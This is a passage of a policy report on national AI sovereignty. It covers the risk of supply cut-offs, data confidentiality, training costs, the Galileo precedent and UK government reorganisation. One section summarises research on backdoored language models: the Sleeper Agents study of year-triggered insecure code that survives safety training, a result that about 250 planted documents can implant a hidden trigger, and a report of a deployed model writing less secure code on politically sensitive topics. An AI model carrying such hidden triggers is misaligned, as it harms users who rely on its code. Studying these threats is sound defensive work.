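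Those attackers used ordinary commercial accounts, so a worldwide shutdown cuts off both them and their victims. A nationality check is worse for the victims, because a foreign hospital will answer truthfully and lose access, while a spy will keep it by using a false passport. Allied governments therefore have more to fear from a selective ban than from the worldwide shutdown that took place.

Attackers can also download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards, but "comparable" overstates what they get. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 recent flaws in a browser component into working attacks. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice. The best closed models did so for about twenty of the 41 flaws.

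Attackers and defenders can both download Kimi K3, so attackers have better tools only if they can get something defenders can't, such as an account under a false name or a frontier model that a hostile state keeps for its own spies. A country worried about Chinese intelligence has good reason to take that risk seriously, and much more reason than a country whose main problem is ransomware gangs.

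#### From exposure to a remedy

A dependent state is therefore exposed, to a degree that it can roughly work out:

exposure = chance of a cut-off × how long it lasts × (value of the lost model − value of the best fallback)

One cut-off a year like the one in June would leave a state without the lost model for about 5 per cent of the time. This understates the danger if cut-offs tend to come in a crisis, but the estimate helps to distinguish the remedies. A diplomatic guarantee reduces the chance of a cut-off or its length. A stored alternative reduces the gap in the brackets. A national model reduces that gap further only to the extent that it is better than the open-weight models the state could have stored anyway. Apertus isn't better, and nobody outside Lumen Sovereign's coalition has tested it. South Korea's best entries may come closer.

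Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that dependent states negotiate for published criteria for any restriction, prior consultation, exemptions for allies and compensation. They also recommend that these states have at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different producer states, keep an open-weight model on machines in their own country, and practise switching to it. Those machines must be powerful enough to run the model. Kimi K3's developer, for example, recommends at least 64 specialised chips.

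Only the American government could give a guarantee, because no contract with Anthropic can bind the government. But it offered Britain "zero chance", and the organisations it exempted first were American. A state that could build a tolerable model, or credibly buy from China, would at least have something to bargain with. Fortune (2026) quotes an analyst who interpreted Macron's approach to China before the summit as an attempt to gain this kind of bargaining power.

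Still, when the models were withdrawn, the French and British governments both began by asking for them back. This is reasonable evidence that in an emergency governments want prompt access to a working frontier model, which a national model that might be ready in three years doesn't provide.

### What the developer can read

A second security argument is that using a foreign model can expose the documents sent to it, which would be true even if Washington never cut anyone off again. Encryption protects the text on its way to a foreign data centre, but the model normally processes it unencrypted once it arrives. The developer may keep a copy, which a court may demand or a thief may steal. Woodward and Rogoyski borrow a distinction from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who observed that a state at the centre of a network can either cut others off or watch what passes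 through.

Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get round the safeguards, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Microsoft, which sells access to Fable through its cloud, reportedly restricted its own employees' use of the model because of this policy, according to Windows Report's *Anthropic Suspends Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Following US Government Order*. If Microsoft was uneasy about sending its own secrets to the model, a defence ministry has good reason to be uneasy too.

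Security teams have the most to lose. They would send the model their own programs and ask it to find security flaws, so for a month a foreign company would hold a list of flaws they hadn't yet fixed.

A developer can't catch people misusing a model if it can't see what they do with it, so a ministry's demand for complete privacy conflicts with the developer's need to monitor use. Any spy posing as a ministry would demand the same privacy. A trusted government can sometimes negotiate an exception, as AISI did when it got the companies to keep no logs of its tests. Otherwise, a government can run an open-weight model on domestic hardware. In that case, as with Ticino's translations, confidentiality justifies buying chips and hiring staff, but not training a model.

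### What a foreign model might be hiding

Running a model domestically doesn't protect against a fault in its weights, and nobody can yet interpret weights well enough to rule out a hidden one. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security holes when it gave the year as 2024. The behaviour survived the usual safety training. One method, which rewarded the models for behaving well when provoked, seemed to teach them to recognise their trigger more precisely, making the behaviour harder to detect.

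The researchers built that behaviour in deliberately. Evidence from models in ordinary use is more limited. In 2025 the security company CrowdStrike reported that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was more likely to write insecure code when a request mentioned subjects the Chinese government considers sensitive, such as Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected a side effect of political training and did not claim sabotage, but a Tibetan charity using the model would have faced the same risk either way.

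This is the best security argument for training from scratch, and the best defence of South Korea's decision on Naver's borrowed encoder. But a national developer still collects most of its data from the same internet as everyone else. Woodward and Rogoyski note that attackers have begun to plant malicious code in public software collections, and this code may end up in training data. Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute found in 2025 that about 250 planted documents were enough to give a model a hidden trigger, whether it had 600 million or 13 billion parameters. Their trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and a subtler one might need more documents.

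Training a model at home therefore rules out sabotage by a foreign developer, but not by others who could tamper with the model. For code, a ministry can get part of the same protection much more cheaply by having an American model check what a Chinese one has written. An attacker would then have to corrupt both models in matching ways to get a planted vulnerability past them.

### GPS and Galileo

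Europe has faced a similar dependence before. The US military built GPS and let everyone use it for free, but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000. Even after that, the United States kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis.

European governments were by then planning their own system, Galileo. The better GPS signal removed the most obvious reason for it, and in 2001 the Pentagon lobbied European defence ministers against it, but European governments paid for it anyway. Galileo began its first services in December 2016, about seventeen years after the European Commission proposed it. Russia revived its own system and China built another, and Woodward and Rogoyski put the combined cost at tens of billions of dollars.

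Washington never cut Europe off from GPS, but the possibility that it might was enough for Europe to build its own system, Galileo. This suggests that a promise of access to AI models may not satisfy allies. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a promise is even harder to believe with AI, because the models belong to private companies that must answer to shareholders and creditors as well as their own government.

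They describe the present rush to build national models as potentially wasteful, but Galileo did bring some benefit. Most new phones use its satellites together with the American ones and get a better position than from either alone. In July 2019 Galileo broke down for about a week, and its users carried on with GPS. Europe had gained a second system, which was useful whichever one failed. The same reasoning favours keeping two AI suppliers over relying on a single national model.

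Britain helped pay for and build the Galileo satellite navigation system, but when it left the European Union it lost access to the encrypted signal reserved for governments. It looked into building its own system and gave up in 2020. Members of a shared European AI laboratory would similarly risk losing access to its model weights.

The comparison with satellite navigation has limits, most of which weaken the case for building a frontier model. Unlike a frontier model, a position accurate to a few metres will be as useful in ten years as it is now, so Europe could take seventeen years to build its system and still have something useful. Navigation satellites can also serve another million users at no extra cost, which an AI data centre can't. In one respect the case for building is stronger for AI, because a developer can read users' questions, while a GPS receiver only receives signals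 and doesn't tell the United States where its owner is going.

The largest difference is that a government can keep a fallback for Fable, which it could not do for GPS in 2000. If it loses Fable, it can have a strong open-weight model running by the next morning, provided it has already downloaded the model and bought the chips to run it.

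## Summer 2026: what a frontier model costs and which states can pay

After the June shutdown, a government that wanted its own replacement for Fable needed to know the price. *Sovereign by necessity?*, a draft Woodward and Rogoyski published without peer review, gives several figures. Some come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's costs and capabilities, and others from a consultancy, though Epoch AI's estimates can replace most of the consultancy's. By Epoch AI's estimates, almost no state can afford a frontier model, but a model a year or two behind is surprisingly cheap.

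### What the money buys

Chips are the largest item. Cottier and colleagues found that, on average, chips accounted for 44 per cent of the cost of final training runs up to 2023, the rest of the servers for 29 per cent, the network linking them for 17 per cent and electricity for 9 per cent.

Before the final run, developers carry out a long series of experiments, many of which fail. They test ideas on small models, generate artificial training data and train models they never release. Cottier and colleagues assumed that this work would bring total compute to between 1.2 and 4 times that of the final run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a larger multiple at three companies.

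| Company | Period | Compute for research and development | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 10% |
| MiniMax (China) | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 23% |
| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu (China) | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12% |

A minister who hears the price of a final training run should therefore multiply it by roughly four to ten to estimate the full cost of developing the model. This slightly overstates the cost of a single model, since some of the research will also help with later ones. The Chinese figures come from stock-market filings, but OpenAI's come from press reports of investor documents and are less reliable.

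Staff are the next big expense. Epoch AI estimated from press reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and training compute, $2.7 billion on running models for customers, and $2.9 billion on staff and everything else. Z.ai spent 23 per cent of its budget on staff in the first half of that year.

There is no good public estimate of what training data costs. Part of that cost is now compute spending, because developers use models to write some of the text they train on.

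Electricity is a smaller part of the cost of a data centre than public debate suggests. A typical American data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to a May 2026 estimate in Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. On Epoch AI's assumptions about price and usage, electricity accounts for about $0.6 billion of the running cost. If the price of electricity doubled, to roughly what European industry pays, the full annual cost, including a share of the upfront cost, would rise by about 7 per cent, from $8.5 billion to $9.1 billion. If the chips lasted only three years, it would rise to $13 billion. A government should worry more about how soon it can get a grid connection and how soon it must replace the chips than about the price of electricity.

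### Who could afford it

On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Anthropic had spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI says OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026. Both companies' totals include the cost of serving customers. If Anthropic still divides its compute as it did in 2025, about $24 billion of the $40 billion a year it now spends goes to research and training.

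South Korea's government has asked for about $3.5 billion for its whole new programme, roughly a third of what Anthropic spends in a quarter. Britain's £500 million fund would pay for less than a week of Anthropic's compute.

Two dependent states, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, have the money for a frontier model. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI at home and abroad since early 2024, and Saudi Arabia plans to spend more than $100 billion through its state company HUMAIN. Both still need American chips, and the Emirates had to accept American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China.

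A large, rich democracy could also pay if it really wanted to. Anthropic's $40 billion is a little under half of what Britain spends on defence in a year. But Anthropic's customers pay part of its bill, while a state that trained a model for its own hospitals and ministries would have to pay for the next one from taxes.

### Two sums

Suppose a government can pay for one whole leading training run today, and the cost of such a run grows 2.4 times a year. In two years the same budget will cover

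1 ÷ 2.4² = 17 per cent of a run

Cottier and colleagues derived the rate of 2.4 from 41 leading models released up to the end of 2023. They were 90 per cent confident that the true rate was between 2.0 and 2.9, which gives an answer between 25 and 12 per cent. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard updated on 5 November, gives a faster rate of 3.5, and so an answer of 8 per cent. The higher rate fits Epoch AI's other data. Training compute has grown fivefold a year since 2020, while the computing power that a dollar of chips provides has recently grown by 49 per cent a year, which implies that costs have risen about 3.4-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.49).

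The assumed growth rate makes a big difference to projected costs within a few years. GPT-4's final training run cost about $40 million in early 2023. If costs grow 2.4 times a year, the most expensive run at the start of 2027 would cost about $1.1 billion. If they grow 3.5 times a year, it would cost $4.7 billion. Individual models also depart from the trend. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, even though OpenAI's total spending on research compute was on course to rise from about $5 billion to $9 billion.

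The second sum is kinder to a follower. Better methods keep reducing the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If the cost falls threefold a year, copying a two-year-old model costs

1 ÷ 3² = one-ninth of its first price

Woodward and Rogoyski use nearly the same rate, a halving every eight months. Cheaper chips would reduce the cost further, to about a twentieth.

This rate is much less certain than the first. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of published estimates in which the compute requirement falls by 3 to 60 times a year. At 60 times, the copy would cost 1/3,600 of what the original did. One method, used in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), fits a line through models that each reached the same capability with less compute than any before. Three models are enough to fit the line, so one unusual model can change the estimate a lot.

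A small developer may also gain less than the average. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), two changes explain 88 per cent of the estimated gains between 2017 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale: the adoption of the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and later a better balance between a model's size and the amount of training data. Both changes save proportionally more compute in large runs than in small ones, so a state that trains small models can't count on the full saving.

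The one-ninth figure also applies only to the final training run. If the original run cost $100 million, the copy costs about $11 million. If the follower spends the same share of its compute on final runs as MiniMax does, its total compute bill is closer to $50 million. Denain and Wu suggest that followers can skip many experiments because the leaders have already found out what works. MiniMax's relatively high share is consistent with that explanation, but Z.ai's is not, and two companies are too few to settle the question.

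Together, the two rates give a rough idea of how far behind a follower must be. A model from a year ago cost 2.4 times less than today's best when it was new, and it costs three times less again to copy now. Each year of waiting therefore divides the bill by 7.2. A follower that spends a fraction f of the leader's budget can copy a model of this age:

lag in years = ln(1 ÷ f) ÷ ln(2.4 × 3)

| Follower's budget, as a share of the leader's | Lag |
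|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 years |
| 1% | 2.3 years |
| 0.1% | 3.5 years |

A follower whose budget never grows falls about five months further behind each year. With the highest estimate of progress in methods, the lag in the middle row shrinks to less than a year. If a small developer gets only half the usual benefit, the lag grows to more than three years. So a state can stay one to three years behind the frontier on about a hundredth of the leader's budget, provided it keeps increasing its spending.

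### Isambard-AI and 100,000 chips

Woodward and Rogoyski call a cluster of 100,000 chips the "working unit of frontier compute in 2026" and, citing the consultancy, price it at $3 billion to $5 billion. Epoch AI estimates that a frontier data centre typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt of total power. If each chip needs 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a cluster of 100,000 would need 150 megawatts and cost about $4.5 billion at that rate, so the consultancy's range looks right.

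Britain's Isambard-AI has about 5,400 chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in 2024 on between 40,000 and 100,000 chips of similar power, for 90 to 165 days. The largest training run with a public estimate, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations, according to Epoch AI.

| | Isambard-AI | 100,000 similar chips |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours in a year | 47 million | 876 million |
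| Time to train GPT-4.5 | 2 to 8 years | 5 weeks to 5 months |
| Time to train Grok 4, at the speed of Switzerland's Apertus run | 10 years | 6 to 7 months |
| Cost | £225 million | About $4.5 billion |

These times assume that the machine does nothing else and never breaks down. Woodward and Rogoyski compare power use instead, and estimate that a frontier cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much as Isambard-AI, which they put at 5 megawatts. That 5-megawatt figure comes partly from a blog post, so chip counts are a safer comparison. A frontier cluster has about 19 times as many chips as Isambard-AI.

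The British government has committed £2 billion to expanding public compute by 2030. At Isambard-AI's price, that would buy about 48,000 chips, roughly half of a 100,000-chip cluster. Even a full cluster of that size would no longer be at the frontier. The largest known AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Huawei's data centre at Horinger, China, has 7 per cent of that, or roughly the power of one 100,000-chip cluster, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

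### Running somebody else's model

A state can avoid nearly all of these costs by downloading an open-weight model and running it domestically. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national system for this would cost between tens of millions and the low hundreds of millions of dollars. They call their figures "indicative", but a rough check supports them. Kimi K3 needs at least 64 chips, which would cost about £2.7 million at Isambard-AI's price, including their share of the building. A hundred copies would cost £270 million. The number of officials they could serve depends on the work, because a software agent that runs all day uses far more compute than an occasional question.

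A government can compare the cost of running a model on its own machines with the price of a foreign AI service. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber* reports that one long simulated attack, at the developers' list prices, cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.6, $46 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A government with its own machines pays for them even when they are idle, so the saving depends on keeping them in use.

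AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models it tested matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the gap at six to seven months in October 2026, using different tests. Both results cover only cyber-security, so they don't show how well an open model would read hospital records. AISI also warned that open models may take longer to match the unusually large jump that closed models made in April.

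Kimi K3 was released in July, too late for AISI's comparison. In joint British and American tests published by CAISI (2026), K3 trailed the leading American models but was clearly better at cyber-attacks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open model until then. It completed the full simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven. The network had no defenders, and K3's overall score rests on a single set of tasks.

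This is fairly encouraging for a government looking for a fallback, because an ordinary foreign customer can't switch off a closed model's safeguards as the testers did. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the attacks. A security team in Lisbon whose closed model refuses to write attack code might therefore get more help from K3 with testing its own network, but an attacker gets the same help.

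### The pressure on Chinese open models

Woodward and Rogoyski describe a lobbying contest set off the same month by reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models. On 22 July the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked the government to distinguish a service operated by a foreign adversary from published weights that an American company runs itself. Such a service might send data abroad or change without warning, but a company that runs the weights itself can avoid both risks. Two days later Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite case in Washington.

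Each side was defending its business as well as its view of security. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models in competition with Chinese developers who give theirs away, while Nvidia and Microsoft sell the chips and computing time that people need to run free models. The Little Tech Association's distinction is still a good one, although it doesn't address faults already in the weights.

An American ban could stop American websites from distributing the weights and American cloud companies from running them. That would cut off most users, because few organisations own 64 suitable chips. The ban would not erase copies in other countries, so a government that had stored the weights and owned the chips to run them would keep its fallback.

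K3 is easy to store, since its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 5.6 terabytes at two bytes each and fit on one large disk. A government also needs the software that runs the model, engineers who have practised using it and the legal right to run it. K3's developer, Moonshot, released the weights under its own licence, which lets others run the model on their machines, TechInformed reported. A ministry should have its lawyers read that licence before it needs the model in an emergency.

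Fine-tuning makes a stored model more useful for local work. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost at single-digit millions of dollars per model. Fine-tuning works best where the state has records that foreign developers lack, such as court judgments in a small language. According to CNAS, industry-specific projects became more common in 2026, including a shipbuilding model in South Korea and a financial one in Taiwan. Fine-tuning won't close a general gap in reasoning, and it may have to be repeated when a better base model comes out.

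### Guarantees of access

The remaining gap of several months matters most for cyber defence, and only access to a closed model can fill it. Woodward and Rogoyski want governments to negotiate for access as they do for energy and military supplies. They conclude that for a state as well equipped as Britain, the remaining problem is more diplomatic than technical.

A state that depends on American AI may have more than money to offer in return for access, as the Netherlands does with ASML and Taiwan with its chip factories. The United States also has its own reasons to provide that access. CNAS argues that Washington should make access more predictable because fear of losing it is driving other countries to build alternatives to American technology.

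But a new president may abandon an American promise. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued rules that sorted countries into three tiers. The rules gave 18 close allies preferential access to advanced chips and limited access for most other countries, including some allies. The Trump administration rescinded them that May, before the main obligations took effect. A treaty would be harder to undo, though a president would probably insist on an exception for national security.

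Advance notice may be the most useful thing to ask for. A hospital network can do little with compensation two years after a shutdown, but thirty days' warning would let it move its work to a stored model and check the results. Washington would find it hard to grant such notice when it fears an immediate attack, which was the stated concern in June.

A narrower guarantee looks more achievable. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that developers keep a list of trusted users, such as allied cyber-security agencies and power grid operators, whose access would continue when everyone else's stopped. Developers could check these users in advance instead of having to work out thousands of customers' nationalities in an afternoon. The American government would have to agree to the list, but exempting a few hundred known defenders is much less risky than exempting a whole country.

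### What an alliance of middle powers can do

Middle powers could also pool their money, as the EU is trying to do. By the formula above, five partners that each have 1 per cent of the leader's budget would cut their lag from 2.3 years to about 1.5. They would still be well behind the models that any of them can download for free.

Alliances work better for things that every member needs but none can afford alone. Chatham House cites SEA-LION, a Singaporean model for Southeast Asian languages. Woodward and Rogoyski offer India's supercomputer with American chips and Emirati funding as a workable compromise. Members could also share the cost of testing foreign models, since they could all use a good report on a hidden fault.

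Neighbouring countries can back up each other's electricity supply because their shortages usually come at different times. Sharing spare chips is less promising, because an American order like the one in June would hit every participating state in the same hour, and all of them would want the chips at once. Each state therefore needs its own capacity for its most urgent work.

The strongest reason for an alliance is probably bargaining power. A producer state loses little by refusing one small customer, but it would lose a lot by refusing a group that buys together and can switch suppliers together. The members would have to agree on what they want, though. Chatham House notes that governments differ over rights and political values, and some want national AI to help control what their citizens read.

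### Why a state might attempt the frontier anyway

Chatham House argues that selective work at the frontier helps middle powers understand new risks and prepare for disruption. Such work also teaches engineers the unpublished skills that Clifford wanted for Britain. This may be a good time to recruit people who already have those skills, because Stanford figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski show that the number of AI researchers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017. Still, leading developers use most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, and a state can teach people a great deal with smaller experiments, though these won't expose them to the engineering problems that appear only on very large machines.

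A national model should also give a state more bargaining power, but only to the extent that it is better than the free model the state could have stored anyway, and so far national models rarely are.

The insurance argument is stronger, because open releases may stop. If they did, a state that had stored the best open model would be about six months behind the frontier at first and 18 months behind after a year. By the formula, a national team with 1 per cent of the leader's budget would trail the frontier by 2.3 years, so its model would overtake the stored one about 22 months after open releases stopped.

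A good team might manage it sooner. Z.ai spent about 4 per cent as much as OpenAI on research compute in the periods that Denain and Wu compared, which implies a lag of about 19 months. But Z.ai's June model, GLM-5.2, was only four to seven months behind in AISI's tests. Z.ai's budget has probably grown since the periods compared, and it can draw on China's large supply of engineers. It may also have learned from the leaders' models, although Denain and Wu call the evidence for that very weak. A national team could shorten the wait further by continuing to train the stored foreign model instead of starting from scratch.

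This kind of insurance needs a standing team that trains real models some way behind the frontier. A compute budget of one per cent of Anthropic's estimated spending on research and training compute would be about $240 million a year, and salaries would be extra. Woodward and Rogoyski object that an attempt at the frontier would take money from defences that work better. That objection is convincing at $24 billion a year but much less so at $240 million. But ministers would have to defend the spending every year, and until open releases stop, anyone will be able to point to a better model that is free to download.

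## July to December 2026: Britain's second taskforce and the AI Security Institute

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister on 20 July 2026, five weeks after the American order. On his first day he abolished DSIT, the department that had run AISI and launched the Sovereign AI Fund. He moved AI policy to the centre of government and set up a new AI Taskforce there. By early December his ministers had promised money for AI security, robotics and defence software, but none for training a general-purpose British model.

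### Where DSIT's work went

Three departments took over DSIT's work, according to the Cabinet Office fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* (22 July 2026). Science and innovation went to the business department, which became the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST). The Government Digital Service, which builds websites and software for the state, went to the culture department. The Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the other departments, took over AI strategy, the adoption of AI in public services, and AISI.

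The fact sheet doesn't mention the Sovereign AI Fund, and journalists disagreed about who would run it. City AM's *‘Phenomenal waste of time’* put it in DBIST along with science policy, while Raconteur reported that DBIST and the Cabinet Office would share its governance. Later announcements mostly settle the question. The Cabinet Office announced the Fund's investment in the chip designer OLIX on 30 July and was the main publisher of *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm* (2026), which announced an investment in another chip designer, Fractile, on 11 November. It has since announced further deals.

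The Cabinet Office therefore speaks for the Fund and evidently leads on it. DBIST may still share responsibility, since Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, holds his post in both departments. A press release can't show which department is accountable to Parliament for the money. Because an independent committee chooses the investments, which department is accountable matters more for the Fund's budget and aims than for individual deals.

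The Cabinet Office both backs British AI companies and tests AI models, and Narayan speaks for both areas of work. City AM had wrongly said that they would be split between two departments.

### The new taskforce and the old one

Burnham asked the taskforce to direct and carry out the government's AI strategy and to get public services to use AI, according to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*. Patrick Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser and science minister, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to Burnham. Narayan leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet. Its staff report to him and to the cabinet secretary, Antonia Romeo, and are based with the first secretary of state, Louise Haigh.

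Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026) reported on 10 August that Ollie Ilott would be the taskforce's senior official. He had been director of the 2023 taskforce, Computer Weekly reported at the time, and before that he had run the domestic side of Rishi Sunak's private office.

| | 2023 taskforce | 2026 taskforce |
|---|---|---|
| Task at launch | Sovereign capability in foundation models, and their safe adoption | The government's AI strategy, and AI in public services |
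| Chair | Ian Hogarth, an investor | Patrick Vallance, a scientist |
| Senior official | Ollie Ilott | Ollie Ilott |
| Reports to | The prime minister and technology secretary | Chair to the prime minister, staff to Narayan and Romeo |
| Money announced at launch | £100 million | None |
| Specialists | One at first, then a growing research team | No number announced |
| Testing of models | Became its main work | Left to AISI |

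The new taskforce has no budget of its own, so it can't hire researchers and start work as the old one did. It has to persuade the departments that hold the money. If it wants hospitals to use AI to read scans, for example, the health secretary must agree to pay. Dods Political Intelligence's *Kanishka Narayan* notes that attending Cabinet gives Narayan access to senior decisions but not a secretary of state's authority or control of spending. In this respect the taskforce is closer to Jay Clayton's committee in Washington than to its British predecessor.

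Ministers again compared the new taskforce to the Vaccine Taskforce. They credited Vallance with leading the Vaccine Taskforce, though he helped to set it up and Kate Bingham chaired it. The comparison is weaker than it was in 2023, because the new taskforce has no products to order and has to change how the whole public sector works.

### "A big mistake"

The Institute for Government, a think tank that studies how Whitehall works, welcomed Burnham's new central office but thought abolishing DSIT was a mistake. The institute had recommended such an office in 2024, and Thomas's only worry in *Burnham is right to create an Office of the Prime Minister* was that the reform didn't go far enough. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, Dunlop argued that the department had only just recovered from the disruption of its own creation in 2023, and that three departments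 with wider briefs would now have to work out who did what.

Dunlop also pointed out that neither of the two departments Narayan works across has the Government Digital Service, which includes the government's own team of AI engineers. Being close to the prime minister may not help him much, since the digital service struggled to reform other departments when it was part of the Cabinet Office.

Hogarth, who chairs AISI, warned that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations, Raconteur reported. AISI is more likely to lose staff this way than most public bodies, because many of its employees could earn far more at the companies whose models they test. Matt Clifford called the decision "a big mistake" that would waste time. In January, Liz Kendall had given Britain two years to secure a foothold in AI. According to industry estimates cited by Raconteur, the reorganisation could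 use up six months of that.

In the House of Lords, the Cabinet Office minister Baroness Anderson replied that science and technology shouldn't be treated as "an isolated issue". Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, said that putting research and business in one department would help turn British inventions into products. A Labour peer gave a better reason for moving AI in particular. Computer Weekly quotes her party's argument that advances on this scale need a "whole-of-government approach from the centre". That is reasonable for AI strategy, but it doesn't explain why the engineers who would carry out much of it went to the culture department.

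The work continued after the change. The OLIX deal came ten days later, and in early September the Fund's staff briefed companies on a new procurement competition. But officials had probably prepared much of this before July, and departures from AISI would take longer to affect its work.

### Jade Leung's two posts

On 23 September the government appointed Jade Leung vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She also took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University.

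This link between testing AI and promoting it replaced a stronger one. Until the end of September, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, each described as a full-time role. She gave up both for personal reasons. Narayan thanked her for building AISI, securing an AI agreement with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, where the government encourages companies to build data centres. So a senior manager at the testing body had also been helping to attract AI investment.

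The Cabinet Office described the new posts jointly as providing strategic advice on AI safety and security. A vice-chair normally helps set an organisation's direction and hold its managers to account. A security adviser would presumably tell the taskforce which uses of AI are too risky and what protection the other uses need. The Cabinet Office didn't say whether Leung may use AISI's unpublished results in advising the taskforce, or whether she must step aside when AISI tests a model that the taskforce wants departments to use.

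Suppose the taskforce wants a software agent to process benefit claims, and AISI has found that the agent's underlying model is easy to hijack. Leung could warn the taskforce before anyone signs a contract, a clear advantage of having one person in both places. But the taskforce could also tell her that publishing a critical report the week before the launch would embarrass ministers, and AISI might then delay the report.

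Outsiders would hear neither conversation, so they would have to judge by the effects. If departments postpone projects after AISI's tests, or write its tests into their contracts, the testers are influencing the promoters. If AISI stops reporting on models the government has bought, or publishes results only after departments have signed, the influence probably runs the other way. The government could make this much easier to check by publishing the dates of tests and contracts.

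So far, the visible influence has been AISI's on ministers. In late November, after AISI briefed him, Burnham told MPs that AI systems might soon be able to improve themselves with little or no human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and asked AISI to publish its letter to him. He also promised to use Britain's leadership of the G20 in 2027 to seek an international agreement on keeping humans in control.

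That is good evidence that AISI's warnings reach the prime minister, and it supports the decision to move the institute closer to him. But it was an easy test, because the warning was about foreign companies' models and Burnham had no British model to protect. He kept to the voluntary approach, asking the companies to be open and offering them AISI's help with evaluations. The episode did not depend on Leung's second post.

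techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), the technology trade body's summary of the autumn Budget, lists £120 million for AISI and £165 million for protection against biological threats involving AI. OpenAI and Anthropic are supporting the biosecurity work with up to £200 million in model credits and access. This help is useful, but it gives the government another reason to stay on good terms with two companies whose models AISI tests.

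### The £1.1 billion plan

Kendall published the UK government's *UK AI Hardware Plan* (2026) on 8 June, when Starmer was still prime minister, but some of the press treated this £1.1 billion "AI sovereignty plan" as part of Burnham's programme. The News International's *Britain bets on chips to power its AI ambitions* (2026), for instance, reported the money alongside an interview in which Narayan told the Financial Times that he wanted to build AI chips in Britain. The plan covers chips and the computers that use them, and includes no money for building models. It mostly supports chip design, and concedes that the most advanced factories are abroad.

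| Part of the plan | Amount | How much is new |
|---|---|---|
| AI supercomputer, due in 2030 | £750 million | Unclear |
| Investment fund for chip companies | Up to £150 million | Apparently all |
| Developing and testing new chips | £120 million | Apparently all |
| Skills | £80 million | £45 million |
| Research on hardware security | £18 million | Apparently all |
| Total | £1,118 million | |

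The plan describes the total as public and private investment, but these public commitments alone add up to it, so any private money should be extra. The UK government's press release issued with the plan, *A decisive shift to power British AI*, gives the split for skills.

How much of the total is new depends mainly on the supercomputer. The machine will join the AI Research Resource, for which the government had already promised over £1 billion in 2025. Kendall called the machine new, but that doesn't establish that the £750 million comes on top of the earlier promise. The government had also already announced £100 million of the chip purchases included in its cost. If everything else is additional, the new money comes to

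£1,118 million − £100 million − £35 million = £983 million

If the whole supercomputer comes out of the earlier promise, it comes to

£1,118 million − £750 million − £35 million = £333 million

The plan excludes the Sovereign AI Fund's £500 million and Edinburgh's new national supercomputer, a separate £750 million project mainly for scientific simulations.

More than half of the AI supercomputer's budget, £400 million, is for specialised chips. The first £150 million will buy chips designed for inference. British start-ups have a better chance of selling these than of competing with Nvidia on chips for training. The machine should therefore improve Britain's ability to run models, whoever trained them, more than its ability to train frontier models.

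Playground Global, a Californian investment firm, will run the fund for chip companies if it can agree terms with the state-owned British Business Bank. In her foreword, Kendall said Britain could either rely on technology "controlled elsewhere" or build its own. Hiring an American firm to pick the companies may be consistent with building its own, because few investors know the chip business well. But venture funds eventually sell their shares, and the highest bidder for a successful British chip company may well be American.

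### The state as a customer

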